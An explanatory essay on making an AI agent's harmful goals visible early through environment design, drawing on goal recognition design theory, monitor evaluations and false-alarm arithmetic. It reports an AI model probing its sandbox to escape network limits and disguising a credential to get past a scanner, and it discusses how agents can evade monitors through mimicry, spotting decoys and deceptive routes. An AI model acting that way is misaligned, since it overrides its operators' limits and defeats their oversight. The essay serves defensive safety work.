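# Designing an AI agent's environment so that harmful intent shows early

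## What it takes for a harmful plan to show itself early

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by using tools. The model picks a tool, receives the result and picks again, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Agents now routinely run commands on a computer, change codebases, call outside services and browse the web on a user's behalf (Wang, Li and Tian, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, 2026). An agent's action space is everything it can do in its environment through the tools, files, accounts and network connections open to it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, identifies this ability to act as the important difference between agents and earlier generative models. An agent with a bad goal can write something harmful,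 as a chatbot can, but it can also delete a database.

Operators have no dependable way to look up an agent's goal. They know the instruction they gave, but "fix this bug" doesn't specify which files the agent may read or which servers it may contact. Wang and colleagues argue that no user can list in advance every permission a task will need, because new sub-goals come up along the way. They add that whether an action is harmful can depend on context, since deleting all the temporary files in a folder may be routine cleanup in one project but cause a loss in another. The observer, whether a person, a program or a second model, therefore has to infer the agent's goal from its actions. The agent's written reasoning helps when it is candid, but a model with a harmful goal has a strong reason not to write it down.

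Misaligned intent here means a goal, or a way of reaching an assigned goal, that the operator did not authorise and would stop. It includes forbidden shortcuts as well as secret long-term agendas. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. The model had orders to post its results on a training benchmark only to Slack, the company's chat tool, but the benchmark's instructions called for a submission on the public code site GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox (the closed environment meant to keep it off the outside network) and made the submission. On another occasion it looked for other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login credential,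 so the model disguised the credential and carried on. It told the user openly that it was getting round the scanner.

In both episodes, the model was pursuing the goal it had been given, so a hidden ambition isn't needed to explain its behavior. The stakes can be much higher than an unwanted code submission. In 2026, OpenAI agents also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers in the field of AI control plan for the possibility that a model is acting against its operators.

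### A coding agent and a key

A coding agent might be assigned to clone a repository (copy a project's code to its own machine), read a configuration file, install a package from the internet, and run the tests. A harmful version of the agent would clone the repository, read an access key from the same configuration file, and send the key to an outside server.

If the log records only the type of each action, both runs produce the same first three entries: clone, file read, outbound connection. By the end of the third step, the harmful agent has sent out the key. The honest run continues to the tests at step four, but that is too late to prevent the theft, and the harmful agent can run the tests too. Deliberately following the steps of a legitimate plan to hide a harmful one is called mimicry. The harmful agent hardly needs it here, because the environment's log doesn't distinguish the two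 runs.

*Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) formalizes this problem. Plans with different goals can share a prefix, or opening steps, and an observer cannot tell the goals apart until the shared prefix ends. The paper measures an environment by its worst case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an agent can take before its actions must reveal its goal. For the coding agent, that number is three, which is the length of the entire harmful plan.

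Now the company sets up an internal mirror, a server on its own network with copies of the packages its developers use. Agents install from the mirror, so legitimate tasks no longer need an outside connection. The outbound attempt at step three is now a distinguishing action, one that occurs in harmful plans but never in legitimate ones. However, the attempt and the harm happen together unless something holds the connection before it opens. Without that hold, the lead time (the time or number of steps between the first distinguishing action and the harm) is zero.

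Moving the key from the configuration file to a vault makes the harmful plan show one step earlier. A vault is a separate service that hands out secrets on request and records who asked. The harmful agent then has to request the key at step two, which the honest agent has no reason to do.

| Environment | Honest run in the log | Harmful run in the log | Giveaway | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
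| Key in the file, packages from the internet | clone, file read, outbound connection, tests | clone, file read, outbound connection | none before the theft | none |
| Key in the file, internal mirror | clone, file read, internal download, tests | clone, file read, outbound attempt | step three | zero steps, unless the network holds the connection |
| Key in a vault, internal mirror | clone, file read, internal download, tests | clone, vault request, outbound attempt | step two | one step |

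One step is enough warning for an automatic pause, but probably not for a person who has to open an email first. The example also assumes that the honest job never needs the key, which is often untrue in real projects. If the tests use the key to log in to a live database, an honest agent will go to the vault too, and the visit will no longer distinguish it from a harmful one. Similarly, if a package is missing from the mirror, an honest agent may try the open internet and set off the alarm. Keeping that signal reliable therefore requires someone to keep the mirror stocked.

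### Four ways to change the environment

The mirror removes an action. A softer version of the same tool puts actions in order, for instance by having the vault release the key only after a person has approved a deployment. Keren and colleagues treat removal as the extreme case of ordering, because removing an action is equivalent to giving it a precondition that nothing can satisfy. They note that ordinary preconditions are often cheaper and easier to put in place. They also let the designer protect useful work formally, by requiring that the easiest route to every goal be no harder after the redesign than before.

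Another way to recognize a harmful plan earlier is to record more of what the agent does, which takes nothing away from the agent. If the log in the original environment had recorded where each connection went and how much data left, a package download and an upload to an unknown server would have looked different at step three. But both agents open the same file at step two, and no sensor on the file can find a difference in that action. Better logging can therefore reveal a harmful plan only once it diverges from the harmless one, and recognizing it earlier requires changing the plans.

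A decoy is something placed in the agent's environment that no legitimate task needs. The company could leave a fake key in the configuration file. The key opens nothing and raises an alarm when anyone tries it. Security engineers call this kind of decoy a honeytoken. The alarm comes after the agent has stolen the key but before anything is lost. The decoy fails if the agent recognises that the key is fake. It also raises a false alarm if an honest agent tries the key because it was asked to check whether a project's keys still work.

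The last tool is to require the agent to commit to a plan or exact command before execution, so that the observer can check later actions against it. The coding agent might have to list the servers it will contact. If a harmful agent lists its outside server, a reviewer can refuse the plan before step one, and if it omits the server, it breaks its commitment at step three. Honest agents also depart from their plans because, as Wang and colleagues stress, they replan when something unexpected happens. The more often they do, the weaker a broken commitment is as evidence of harmful intent.

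### Detecting, preventing and deterring

These tools can detect intent, prevent harm or deter the agent, and it is easy to credit a measure with one of these when it achieves another. Detection means finding out what the agent is trying to do. Prevention means keeping the key inside, whatever the agent intended. Deterrence means the agent does not try to take the key because it expects to fail or be caught. A log that someone reads after the theft detects it but does not prevent it. A firewall that silently drops the outbound connection prevents the theft, but the operator doesn't learn of the attempt, and the same agent goes on to its next task with the same goal.

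OpenAI's sandbox failed as a preventive measure after an hour. But an agent told to post to Slack had no reason to probe the sandbox, so the hour of probing gave any monitor that could stop the session time to act. OpenAI paused access to the model and then built such a monitor, which follows the whole session, can pause it, and lets the user decide whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents with the new safeguards on, they caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging, though replaying known incidents is an easy test.

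Deterrence makes harmful intent harder to detect. An agent that behaves well because it expects a trap gives no sign of what it would do where it expects none. This hardly matters if the operator only wants the key to stay inside, but it matters a good deal if the operator is using the agent's clean record to decide whether to give it wider access.

Detection also has to come at the right moment, and a monitor can have a high catch rate without achieving this. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) built 9,429 model-written runs of coding agents and marked the step at which each rogue run leaves its authorised task. They then measured how often a monitor's alert fell on that step or within the next three. A guard with 847 fixed patterns flagged 86% of the rogue runs in the held-out test, but only 23% of those alerts fell within the window, compared with 24% expected for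 alerts at randomly chosen steps. On average, the guard fired five steps before anything had gone wrong, and it also flagged 78% of the clean runs.

An alarm that goes off inside the shared prefix flags harmless runs too, so it does not count as early detection. In the coding example, it would flag everyone who clones a repository. A language model acting as judge did far better in the same test. It flagged 95% of rogue runs and 5.6% of clean ones, and 89% of its alerts on rogue runs came in the window. Its timing was weakest on agents that raised their own access rights and on agents that moved data out, which is what happens in the stolen key case. A window of three further steps is also generous, since the coding example allows only one, even with a vault.

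### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

A monitor that wrongly flags 5.6% of clean runs may look good enough to deploy. Whether it is depends on how many runs are harmful to begin with, and the rule for working this out is Bayes' theorem. Write *H* for a harmful session and *A* for an alarm. The chance that a session is harmful, given that the alarm went off, is

$$P(H \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(A \mid H)\,P(H) + P(A \mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}$$

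Here *P(H)* is the base rate, *P(A | H)* is the share of harmful sessions that set off the alarm, and *P(A | ¬H)* is the false alarm rate, the share of harmless sessions that set it off.

Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful, so a million sessions contain 100 harmful ones. A sensitive alarm catches 90% of these and fires on 1% of the harmless sessions. It produces 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so about 0.9% of its alerts are correct. A narrow alarm catches 50% of the harmful sessions and fires on 0.001% of the harmless ones. It produces 50 true alerts and about 10 false ones, so about 83% are correct. The narrow alarm misses half of the harmful sessions, but people will keep reading its alerts because most of them are correct.

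This argument is old in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag only about one in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms were to be real. Cutting the catch rate from 100% to 70% lowers that share only to 58%, but if false alarms rise to 100 a day, about 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor for a detector is its ability to avoid flagging harmless activity.

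OpenAI's internal monitoring offers a rough check on whether one in 10,000 is a sensible base rate to assume for AI agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, many of them deliberate tests by OpenAI's own staff, and no real conversation reached the highest level. That is fewer than one alert in 10,000 sessions even with the tests included, though the figure leaves out anything the monitor missed. At a base rate of one in 10,000, roughly one in 600 of the *StepShield* judge's alarms would be correct.

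Tests of detectors rarely show how many alerts would be false in practice, because they contain far more harm than real work does. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) reviewed eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. Their own experiments use agents that an outsider has hijacked with planted instructions, but the same arithmetic applies to agents that form harmful plans themselves. One detector they trained ranks a random attacked session above a random harmless one about 88% of the time. If 2% of sessions contain attacks, it gives 12.2 false alerts for every true one, and if 0.1% do, only four alerts in a thousand are real. A released monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request held up better on unfamiliar data.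 At a 2% attack rate, about 10% of its alerts would be real using an open model, and 32% using Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Abbasi and colleagues also found that the same trained detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. Environment design can make hard negatives rarer, which a better detector cannot do. A mirror gives honest agents less reason to open outside connections, and a vault gives them less reason to handle keys, so fewer honest sessions resemble theft.

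The other limit is how many false alarms and approval requests people can handle before they stop paying attention. Based on studies of plant operators, Axelsson thought most would stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings were false. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that, on test data, between 39.4% and 57.9% of current agent monitors' alarms concerned safe sessions, and that sorting by the monitor's own score did not cleanly separate these from the real ones. Frequent requests for approval also wear people out. Fifteen of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems that Wang and colleagues examined ask the user to approve actions as they come up, and a single request to reorganise some login code can trigger dozens of prompts.

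It therefore makes sense to start from the number of false alarms people can tolerate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) fixes a budget for false alarms, then chooses the threshold that catches the most harm within it. It matters whether that budget counts false alarms per step or per session. A monitor that judges each step separately and wrongly flags one harmless step in 1,000 will flag nearly 10% of harmless 100-step sessions, if its errors are independent. Waiting for more evidence before acting can also reduce false alarms, and *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses rules for how long to wait after a signal. However, waiting uses up lead time, and in the coding agent's case there is only one step of it.

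Several narrow alarms are more promising. Two alarms that each catch half the harmful sessions and each fire on 0.001% of harmless ones would together catch 75% of the harmful sessions, and about 79% of the sessions they flag would still be harmful. These figures assume that the alarms fail independently, which they probably won't if the agent has recognised one decoy and is looking for the next.

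## The airport terminal and the theory of goal recognition design

Goal recognition is the area of AI research that deals with inferring an agent's goal from the actions it has taken so far. A recogniser takes a list of possible goals and a record of actions, and returns the goals that fit the record. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) studied the agent's environment instead of the recogniser. They asked how far any agent could get before its goal became clear, and which changes to the environment would make the goal clear sooner. The designer does this work before an agent arrives, when there are no actions to interpret, so the analysis has to cover every route an agent might take.

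One example of goal recognition design is an airport terminal, drawn as a grid of cells. Passengers enter through a single door, with the domestic gates at the far left and the international gates at the far right. Airport officials want to know early who is heading where. A passenger on a shortest route can walk straight ahead for up to four steps before having to turn and reveal which gates they are heading for. Many shortest routes turn earlier, but worst case distinctiveness (WCD) measures only the worst case, so it is four. A barrier directly in front of the door reduces the WCD to zero, because every passenger then has to turn left or right on the first step. Nobody has to walk further, since each gate already had a shortest route that began with a turn.

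### States, plans and sensors

Keren and colleagues published the full account of the theory in 2019, using a model from automated planning. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment, such as which cell the passenger is in. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the agent can take it. Taking the action makes some facts true and others false, and each action has a cost of zero or more. There are at least two possible goals. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one of them, and a path is any sequence of actions that a plan can begin with.

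The designer also has to decide which plans are legal, meaning which ones an agent might follow. The legal plans may be only the optimal ones for each goal, or any that fall within a fixed margin of optimal. A sensor model lists the observations that each action may produce, which can include no observation at all. Two actions may produce the same observation, and a noisy sensor may produce different observations for the same action.

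A path is non-distinctive if it belongs to a legal plan for one goal and the observer may see a record of it that also fits a legal plan for another goal. WCD is the cost of the most expensive path of this kind:

$$WCD(R) = \max_{\vec{\pi} \in \vec{\Pi}^{nd}(R)} C_A(\vec{\pi})$$

Here *R* is the whole setting (environment, goals, legal plans and sensors), $\vec{\Pi}^{nd}(R)$ is the set of non-distinctive paths, and $C_A(\vec{\pi})$ is the cost of path $\vec{\pi}$ to the agent. If every action has a cost of one, WCD is a number of steps. The empty path, on which the agent has done nothing yet, is always non-distinctive, so WCD is never negative.

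Every prefix of a non-distinctive path is also non-distinctive. The goal of a run may therefore be ambiguous at first, but once it becomes clear, it stays clear. Keren and colleagues point out that this doesn't hold for recognisers that rank goals by probability, where a goal can look clear at one step and doubtful again a little later. A language model that scores each step of an agent's run for suspicion is closer to that kind of recogniser, so a WCD calculation can't guarantee when the model's score will settle.

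The terminal also shows how much depends on the choice of legal plans. Suppose passengers may stray from a shortest route by up to two steps. A passenger can step right, walk four steps ahead and step back to the left, which takes six steps and leaves both gates open. WCD is now six. The single barrier makes no difference, because this passenger simply walks around it, and the airport needs three barriers to get back to zero. (Elsewhere in the 2019 paper, the authors put the allowance needed for a WCD of six at four steps, but the route just described needs only two.)

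Missing sensors raise WCD again, even for passengers who never stray, because a step into a cell without a sensor goes unobserved. With the barrier in place, a passenger can then take one step without their goal being recognised, and a single camera beside the door brings WCD back to zero. Without the barrier, WCD rises from four to five, because a passenger bound for the international gates can reach the far wall and take the first step to the right unseen. A domestic passenger has no such extra step. WCD can therefore differ from goal to goal, so someone worried about theft should look at the figure for the harmful goal.

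### WCD for the coding agent

The coding agent from the previous section is simple enough to calculate WCD by hand, if each action counts as one. Its honest and harmful runs produce the same first three log entries, so WCD is three. Recording the destination of each connection lowers WCD to two, as does adding the internal mirror. Using the mirror and the vault together lowers it to one.

If the harm comes at the last of a harmful plan's *n* steps, the lead time follows directly:

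$$\text{lead time} = n - WCD_{\text{harm}} - 1$$

where $WCD_{\text{harm}}$ is the WCD for the harmful goal. This gives the lead times found earlier, zero steps for the mirror alone and one with the vault added. In the original environment it gives minus one, which means that the theft is over before the observer can recognise it.

### Four kinds of change and a rule about cost

The barrier removes an action. Ordering actions is less restrictive. For example, the airport could leave the floor open but require passengers for the domestic gates to first collect a key from the corner to the left of the door, and WCD would again be zero. The other two changes affect what the observer can see. Placing a sensor makes an unseen action visible. Sharpening a sensor lets the observer distinguish actions that used to look the same, as when a camera that reported only a passenger's zone starts to report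 the exact move.

*Goal Recognition Design with Non-Observable Actions* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2016) gives a clear example of how much a single sensor can achieve. A truck has to distribute three objects among three places, and there are two possible delivery goals. If the observer sees everything, WCD is one. If a roof over the loading depot hides everything except the truck's movements, WCD rises to eight, because the truck starts on the same route for both goals and can complete all eight steps of one delivery without the observer knowing which delivery it was. Putting a sensor on one object brings WCD back to one. Removing actions doesn't help here, because any removal would make a delivery longer or impossible.

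Some settings need both added sensors and restrictions on actions. For example, a robot stacks blocks behind a screen, and the observer can hear the gripper working but can't tell which block it is moving. WCD is three, and a sensor on one block reduces it to one. The designer then restricts the gripper so that it can only open wider, which forces the robot to lift that block first if it has one of the two goals. This reduces WCD to zero. Forbidding the robot to move any of the blocks would have made a goal unreachable.

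The restriction on all this is the rule that no goal may become costlier to reach. If *R′* is the setting after the redesign and $C^*(g)$ is the cost of the cheapest plan for goal *g*, the rule is

$$C^*_{R'}(g) \le C^*_{R}(g) \quad \text{for every goal } g$$

Keren and colleagues introduced this rule in 2014 as a matter of "user comfort". For an AI agent, it formally limits how much useful work an operator gives up for safety. The mirror and the vault both satisfy the rule, since the honest job still takes four steps. But if the tests need the key, the honest agent has to make a separate trip to the vault, which brings the job to five steps and breaks the rule. A real operator would probably accept one extra step, and the designer can loosen the rule to allow a bounded increase.

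The rule gives limited protection, though, because it covers only the listed goals and preserves only the most efficient route to each. A redesign could satisfy the rule and still remove every alternative an honest agent falls back on when something breaks.

The rule also covers the harmful goal, which is odd in a security setting, since an operator has no wish to keep theft easy. But the proof that removing or ordering actions can't raise WCD relies on the rule, so simply exempting the harmful goal loses that guarantee. If the shortest theft becomes longer, some longer thefts previously excluded from the model become legal plans, and some of these may have more steps in common with honest work. Something similar happens in the terminal, where forcing all passengers through the cell to the right of the door lengthens some journeys and raises WCD.

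Better sensors need no such rule. They change what the observer sees and leave the agent's legal paths as they were. Two paths that used to look alike may now look different, but two that looked different can't start to look alike. The new set of non-distinctive paths therefore lies inside the old one, and the most expensive path in the smaller set can't cost more than the most expensive path in the larger:

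$$\vec{\Pi}^{nd}(R') \subseteq \vec{\Pi}^{nd}(R) \;\Rightarrow\; WCD(R') \le WCD(R)$$

The same argument puts a figure on the limits of logging: WCD with every action visible is the lowest that better sensors can reach.

### How a planner does the calculation

The direct way to find WCD is to list the paths and check each one. The search can drop a path as soon as it becomes distinctive, but it still has to solve a new recognition problem for every path it examines, which is impractical in large settings. Keren and colleagues' latest-split method instead turns the task into an ordinary planning problem that existing software can solve.

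The planner routes two passengers, one to each gate, who leave the door together. A step costs *C* for one passenger, but a step they take together costs 2*C* − ε in total, where ε is a small discount. Once they split up, they can't earn the discount again. The planner minimizes their total cost, so it keeps them together as long as their shortest routes allow. The number of steps before they split is the WCD.

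The discount has to be small enough that neither passenger takes a detour to walk with the other. A detour adds at least one step, so the total discount must stay below one step, which means ε < 1/WCD. WCD isn't known yet, but it can't exceed the number of steps to the second-farthest goal, because two routes can't share more steps than the shorter one has. In the terminal that number is six, so any ε below one sixth works.

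When some actions are unseen or ambiguous, the two passengers' steps only have to look the same. A later version of the method therefore makes each passenger declare the observation that an action produces. One passenger gets the discount for declarations that match the other's and for actions that no sensor picks up. With more than two goals, the planner handles them in pairs and takes the largest result.

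The program chooses the changes with a second search that runs on top of the first. It calculates WCD for the original environment, then with each change alone, then with every pair, and so on, until WCD reaches zero or the budget runs out. Because it tries smaller sets first, it finds the fewest changes that achieve the lowest WCD.

The number of combinations grows quickly, but many are pointless. Each WCD calculation also yields the pair of plans that stay indistinguishable longest. A change that affects no action in that pair leaves the plans indistinguishable for just as long, so it can't lower WCD. Keren and colleagues prove that the program can skip such changes without missing the best solution, as long as the changes don't interfere with one another and never create new non-distinctive paths. In a set of space-station problems with every action visible, skipping them raised the number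 of problems the search could finish in half an hour from 60 to 120.

### The 2019 experiments

The 2019 tests covered more than 3,700 problems from eight planning domains, each with two possible goals. Keren and colleagues allowed four changes per problem and required that the optimal plan for each goal be no worse than before. They tested every domain with all actions visible, then with a random selection of actions hidden. They also tested blurred and noisy sensors, with broadly similar results. The table shows the average reduction in WCD for agents that follow an optimal plan, and the share of problems in which WCD fell.

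| Domain | All actions visible: removing and ordering actions | Some actions unseen: placing sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 1.29 (82%) | 1.35 (84%) |
| Grid with locks and keys | 0.57 (50%) | 1.1 (81%) |
| Spelling words with blocks | 0.52 (61%) | 1.82 (76%) |
| Package delivery | 1.78 (58%) | 2.53 (79%) |
| Intrusion detection | 0 (0%) | 1.73 (71%) |
| Depots | 0.25 (23%) | 0.35 (50%) |
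| Campus | 1.01 (50%) | 0.92 (79%) |
| Space-station maintenance (in cost, not steps) | 0 (0%) | 1.5 (17%) |

Most of these gains are modest. In grid navigation, average WCD was 10.1 when everything was visible, and adding up to four barriers or ordering rules reduced it by little more than one step.

Intrusion detection is the domain closest to the concerns of AI security. Removing or ordering actions did not reduce WCD in this domain, whether or not the observer could see every action. When some actions were hidden, adding sensors cut WCD by 1.73 steps on average and helped in 71% of problems. This is probably because the plans diverged almost immediately, with WCD averaging only 1.1 steps under full visibility, so removing or ordering actions could improve little. Hiding some actions raised the average to 3.5 steps, and the sensors reversed much of that increase.

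This suggests that an operator should first calculate WCD as if the log recorded everything. If the result is low, the operator should improve the logs before removing any options from honest agents. If it is high, only a change to the agents' options will help.

The intrusion results don't support much more than this. The researchers had to shrink the problems so that the planner could solve them, and the setup doesn't label one goal an attack and the other legitimate work. They also chose which actions to hide at random, whereas real blind spots tend to cover particular kinds of action. In the 2016 paper, hiding a random fifth of the actions in grid navigation raised average WCD by about 7%, from 10.36 to 11.1. In a delivery domain, Keren and colleagues hid only the loading and unloading, which satellite images of trucks would miss, and average WCD rose by 29%, from 3.77 to 4.87. The comparison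 is rough because the domains differ, but a log that misses all file contents may well be worse than one that misses a random fifth of all actions.

### Chance, real behaviour and other objectives

The original theory assumes that actions always work. *Goal Recognition Design with Stochastic Agent Action Outcomes*, by Wayllace, Hou and colleagues, drops this assumption. Its agent sometimes tries to move and stays where it is, like a robot whose wheels slip. Such an agent can't rely on a fixed plan, so it needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state it may end up in. An observer can't tell two goals apart as long as the best policies for them prescribe the same actions.

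The plain maximum breaks down here, because an unlucky robot could slip forever and run up an infinite cost without revealing anything. Wayllace and colleagues use the expected cost instead:

$$WCD(P) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V_\pi(s_0)$$

Π is the set of shared partial policies, and $V_\pi(s_0)$ is the average cost of getting from the start to a point where the shared part ends. If each step in the terminal worked nine times out of ten, the four-step walk would take about 4.4 attempts on average. This average is a reasonable way to compare designs, but it is no longer a bound on any single run.

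They tested 16 problems with these odds and blocked up to three actions in each. WCD fell in eight of them. In two others, they confirmed that blocking actions could not help, because each goal had only one best policy and blocking any part of it would make the goal harder to reach. The problem is at least NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. One instance was still unfinished after two days.

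The older exact methods needed more than an hour for a single 13-by-13 grid. Their slowness was one of two complaints that led Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) to a different approach in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*. They trained a neural network on simulated grids to predict WCD, then used the network to choose changes to the environment step by step.

They also objected to the assumption that people follow shortest routes. They paid 200 online workers to steer through small grids and held out some of the workers for testing. The shortest-route assumption predicted 71% of the held-out workers' moves, while a model trained on the other workers' moves predicted 84%. A second group of 200 workers then steered through redesigned grids. Redesigns that used the learned model produced the least overlap between the routes of workers heading for different goals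 and made it easiest for a standard algorithm to infer a worker's goal from part of a route.

The method of Kasumba and colleagues loses the original theory's guarantee because it compares only the route their model predicts for each goal, instead of every legal route. A low figure therefore means that agents will usually show their goals early, but an agent that takes a rare route may still hide its goal. The method also assumes that behaviour stays the same after the redesign and that the observer sees everything. For AI agents, data would be a further problem, since operators have huge logs of honest runs but very few harmful ones to learn from.

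*Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) describes a program that computes a library of the best plans for each goal and then removes actions to improve whatever measure the designer chooses. On problems that both methods improved, it matched or beat the 2014 method on WCD. It was also much faster, taking about one second in the domain with locks and keys, where the older method took two minutes. However, it improved WCD in only about 16% of the 300 test environments within 15 minutes.

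One measure they tried is goal privacy, where the designer wants agents to keep their goals hidden. In one version of the terminal, removing four moves forces every passenger to walk four steps straight ahead before revealing a destination. An AI agent's environment can easily hide goals in this way by accident. If all work goes through one general-purpose command tool, and the log records only that the agent used it, honest and harmful runs look the same in the log from beginning to end.

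All of these methods change the environment before the agent starts acting. In *Active Goal Recognition Design*, Gall, Ruml and Keren let the observer change it while the agent is acting. They argue that the existing measures suit this setting badly, and propose another. Live changes could be useful with AI agents, because an operator could leave a tool available to every agent and withdraw it only in runs where the goal was still in doubt.

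### How well the assumptions fit AI agents

The designer has to list the goals that WCD compares. This is easy for an airport with two sets of gates, but a coding agent may receive thousands of different tasks, and nobody can list every way of causing harm. Adding a goal can never lower WCD, because all the old pairs of goals remain. Suppose the company also has release jobs, which clone the repository and then fetch the same key from the vault to sign a build. Unless the observer knows which job the agent has, the vault request no longer distinguishes theft from honest work, so WCD for the harmful goal rises from one to two and the lead time disappears. Telling the observer the agent's task would restore the lead time.

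A harmful goal missing from the list is worse, because the calculation doesn't cover it. In the 2014 model, once an observer has seen more actions than the WCD, at most one listed goal still fits. If none does, an operator could treat that as an alarm, but honest agents would also set it off when they do things that no designer foresaw. Newer research hasn't removed this limitation. *WoRD* (2026), which infers where a moving agent is heading from noisy observations, still starts from a finite set of destinations that the observer knows.

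The assumption that agents are near-optimal is just as problematic. Language-model agents retry, look around and repeat themselves, so a realistic model has to let them stray a lot. In the intrusion-detection domain, with everything visible, letting agents stray by up to three steps raised average WCD from 1.1 to 4.9.

In the coding agent example, the effect of extra steps depends on which agent takes them. If the harmful agent has three extra steps in the environment with the mirror and the vault, it can finish the whole honest job before requesting the key and sending it out. WCD rises from one to four, but the lead time is still one step because the vault request still comes before the theft. If honest agents have just one extra step and sometimes use it to look in the vault for no good reason, WCD rises only to two, but the lead time falls to zero. An operator who cares about stopping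 harm should therefore optimise lead time directly, since a low WCD is only a rough guide to it. The example also shows where false alarms come from, because in the model a distinguishing action proves the agent's goal only while honest agents keep to the plans the designer declared legal.

The theory also assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly, even when the observer doesn't. Keren and colleagues noted in 2019 that every existing model made this assumption, and named agents with partial knowledge as a direction for future work. The assumption rules out decoys such as fake passwords, because an agent that knew everything about its environment would know which password was fake and would never try it.

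Finally, the theory assumes that the agent ignores being watched. Researchers call this the keyhole setting, and *WoRD* adopts it too. In the terminal, a passenger who walks straight ahead for four steps does so only because the route is short. The proof that better sensors never raise WCD depends on this assumption, because it holds the legal paths fixed while the sensors change. A passenger who notices a new camera and wants to avoid it may take a different path.

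## An agent that hides its destination on purpose

A passenger who knows they are being watched in an airport can walk towards the wrong gates for a while and double back later. The detour takes time, so there is a limit to how long a passenger with a flight to catch can keep it up.

### A budget for detours

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2015), in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, gave each agent a budget of extra steps. A plan π for goal *g* is legal if

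$$C(\pi) \le C^*(g) + b_g$$

where $b_g$ is the budget and $C^*(g)$ is again the cost of the cheapest plan. In a special case they call bounded deception, everyone takes a shortest route except agents heading for one sensitive goal. Those agents spend their budget following a shortest route to somewhere else, and the question is how far they can follow it and still reach their real goal in time.

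In the terminal, passengers for both sets of gates can share four steps. After that, each step a deceptive passenger takes towards the wrong gates adds two steps to the route, one out and one back. With a budget of two extra steps, the passenger can therefore hide the destination for one more step, so WCD rises from four to five.

A larger budget can never lower WCD, because every plan that was legal before stays legal. When Keren and colleagues tested budgets of up to seven steps in four planning domains, WCD rose steadily with the budget. It rose further when every agent could stray than when only the deceptive ones could, so an operator who lets honest agents stray also makes harmful ones harder to detect early.

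Redesigning the environment still helped. With a budget of four steps for everyone, removing up to four actions lowered WCD in 42% of the grid-navigation problems. But a particular fix can stop working abruptly, as the airport's single barrier does once passengers have two steps to spare. Kasumba and colleagues note that research on suboptimal agents has mostly covered agents that deviate a limited number of times, and an agent without a deadline may have no such limit.

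### Misleading an observer who weighs probabilities

WCD treats each goal as either possible or ruled out, but many observers hold degrees of belief. Deceptive path planning is the study of routes that manipulate those beliefs. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) traces its formal study to Masters and Sardina's work of 2017. A step is deceptive if the observer does not rate the real goal as more likely than all the others, according to the definition summarised in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

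An agent can achieve this by exaggeration, which means heading for a false goal, or by ambiguity, which means staying noncommittal for as long as possible. How well either works depends on how the observer forms beliefs. A simplified version of the model that Suttle and colleagues use is

$$P(g \mid \text{route}) = \frac{P(g)\,e^{-\Delta_g}}{\sum_{g'} P(g')\,e^{-\Delta_{g'}}}$$

Here *P(g)* is the observer's initial belief that the agent is heading for *g*, and $\Delta_g$ is the number of steps the agent would have wasted so far if it were.

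An observer initially thinks an international passenger is equally likely to be going to the international or the domestic gates. After the four steps that both routes share, the observer still puts the chance of international at 50%. The passenger then takes one step towards the domestic gates, which would waste two steps for an international passenger and none for a domestic one, so the estimate drops to 12%. A step back returns it to 50%, and the seventh step raises it to 88%. An honest international passenger reaches 88% at step five. The detour therefore adds two steps to the walk and delays recognition by two steps, and after the first of them the observer is wrongly 88% sure that the passenger is domestic.

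This observer is easy to fool because it assumes that everyone takes roughly the shortest route, and so doesn't allow for a passenger who chooses a route to mislead it.

### A game between agent and observer

In *Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains* (2017), Ang, Chan and colleagues modeled an agent and an observer that reason about each other. They argued that WCD and shortest plans no longer describe what the agent will do once being recognized has consequences for it.

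The observer moves first, by blocking a limited number of connections on a map or attaching a penalty to them. The agent then learns its target, which is chosen at random, while the observer knows only the possible targets and the odds of each. From then on, both sides act at the same time, with the agent moving to a neighbouring point and the observer choosing one target to guard. The observer sees the agent's moves, but the agent can't see which target the observer is guarding.

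The game is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains the other loses. The observer gains *d* for every step the agent takes, plus *q* whenever it guards the right target. The agent collects a fixed reward on arrival. If the observer's choice depends only on the agent's current position *s*, the agent's best response is a shortest-path calculation in which each step costs

$$d + q\,f_\theta(s)$$

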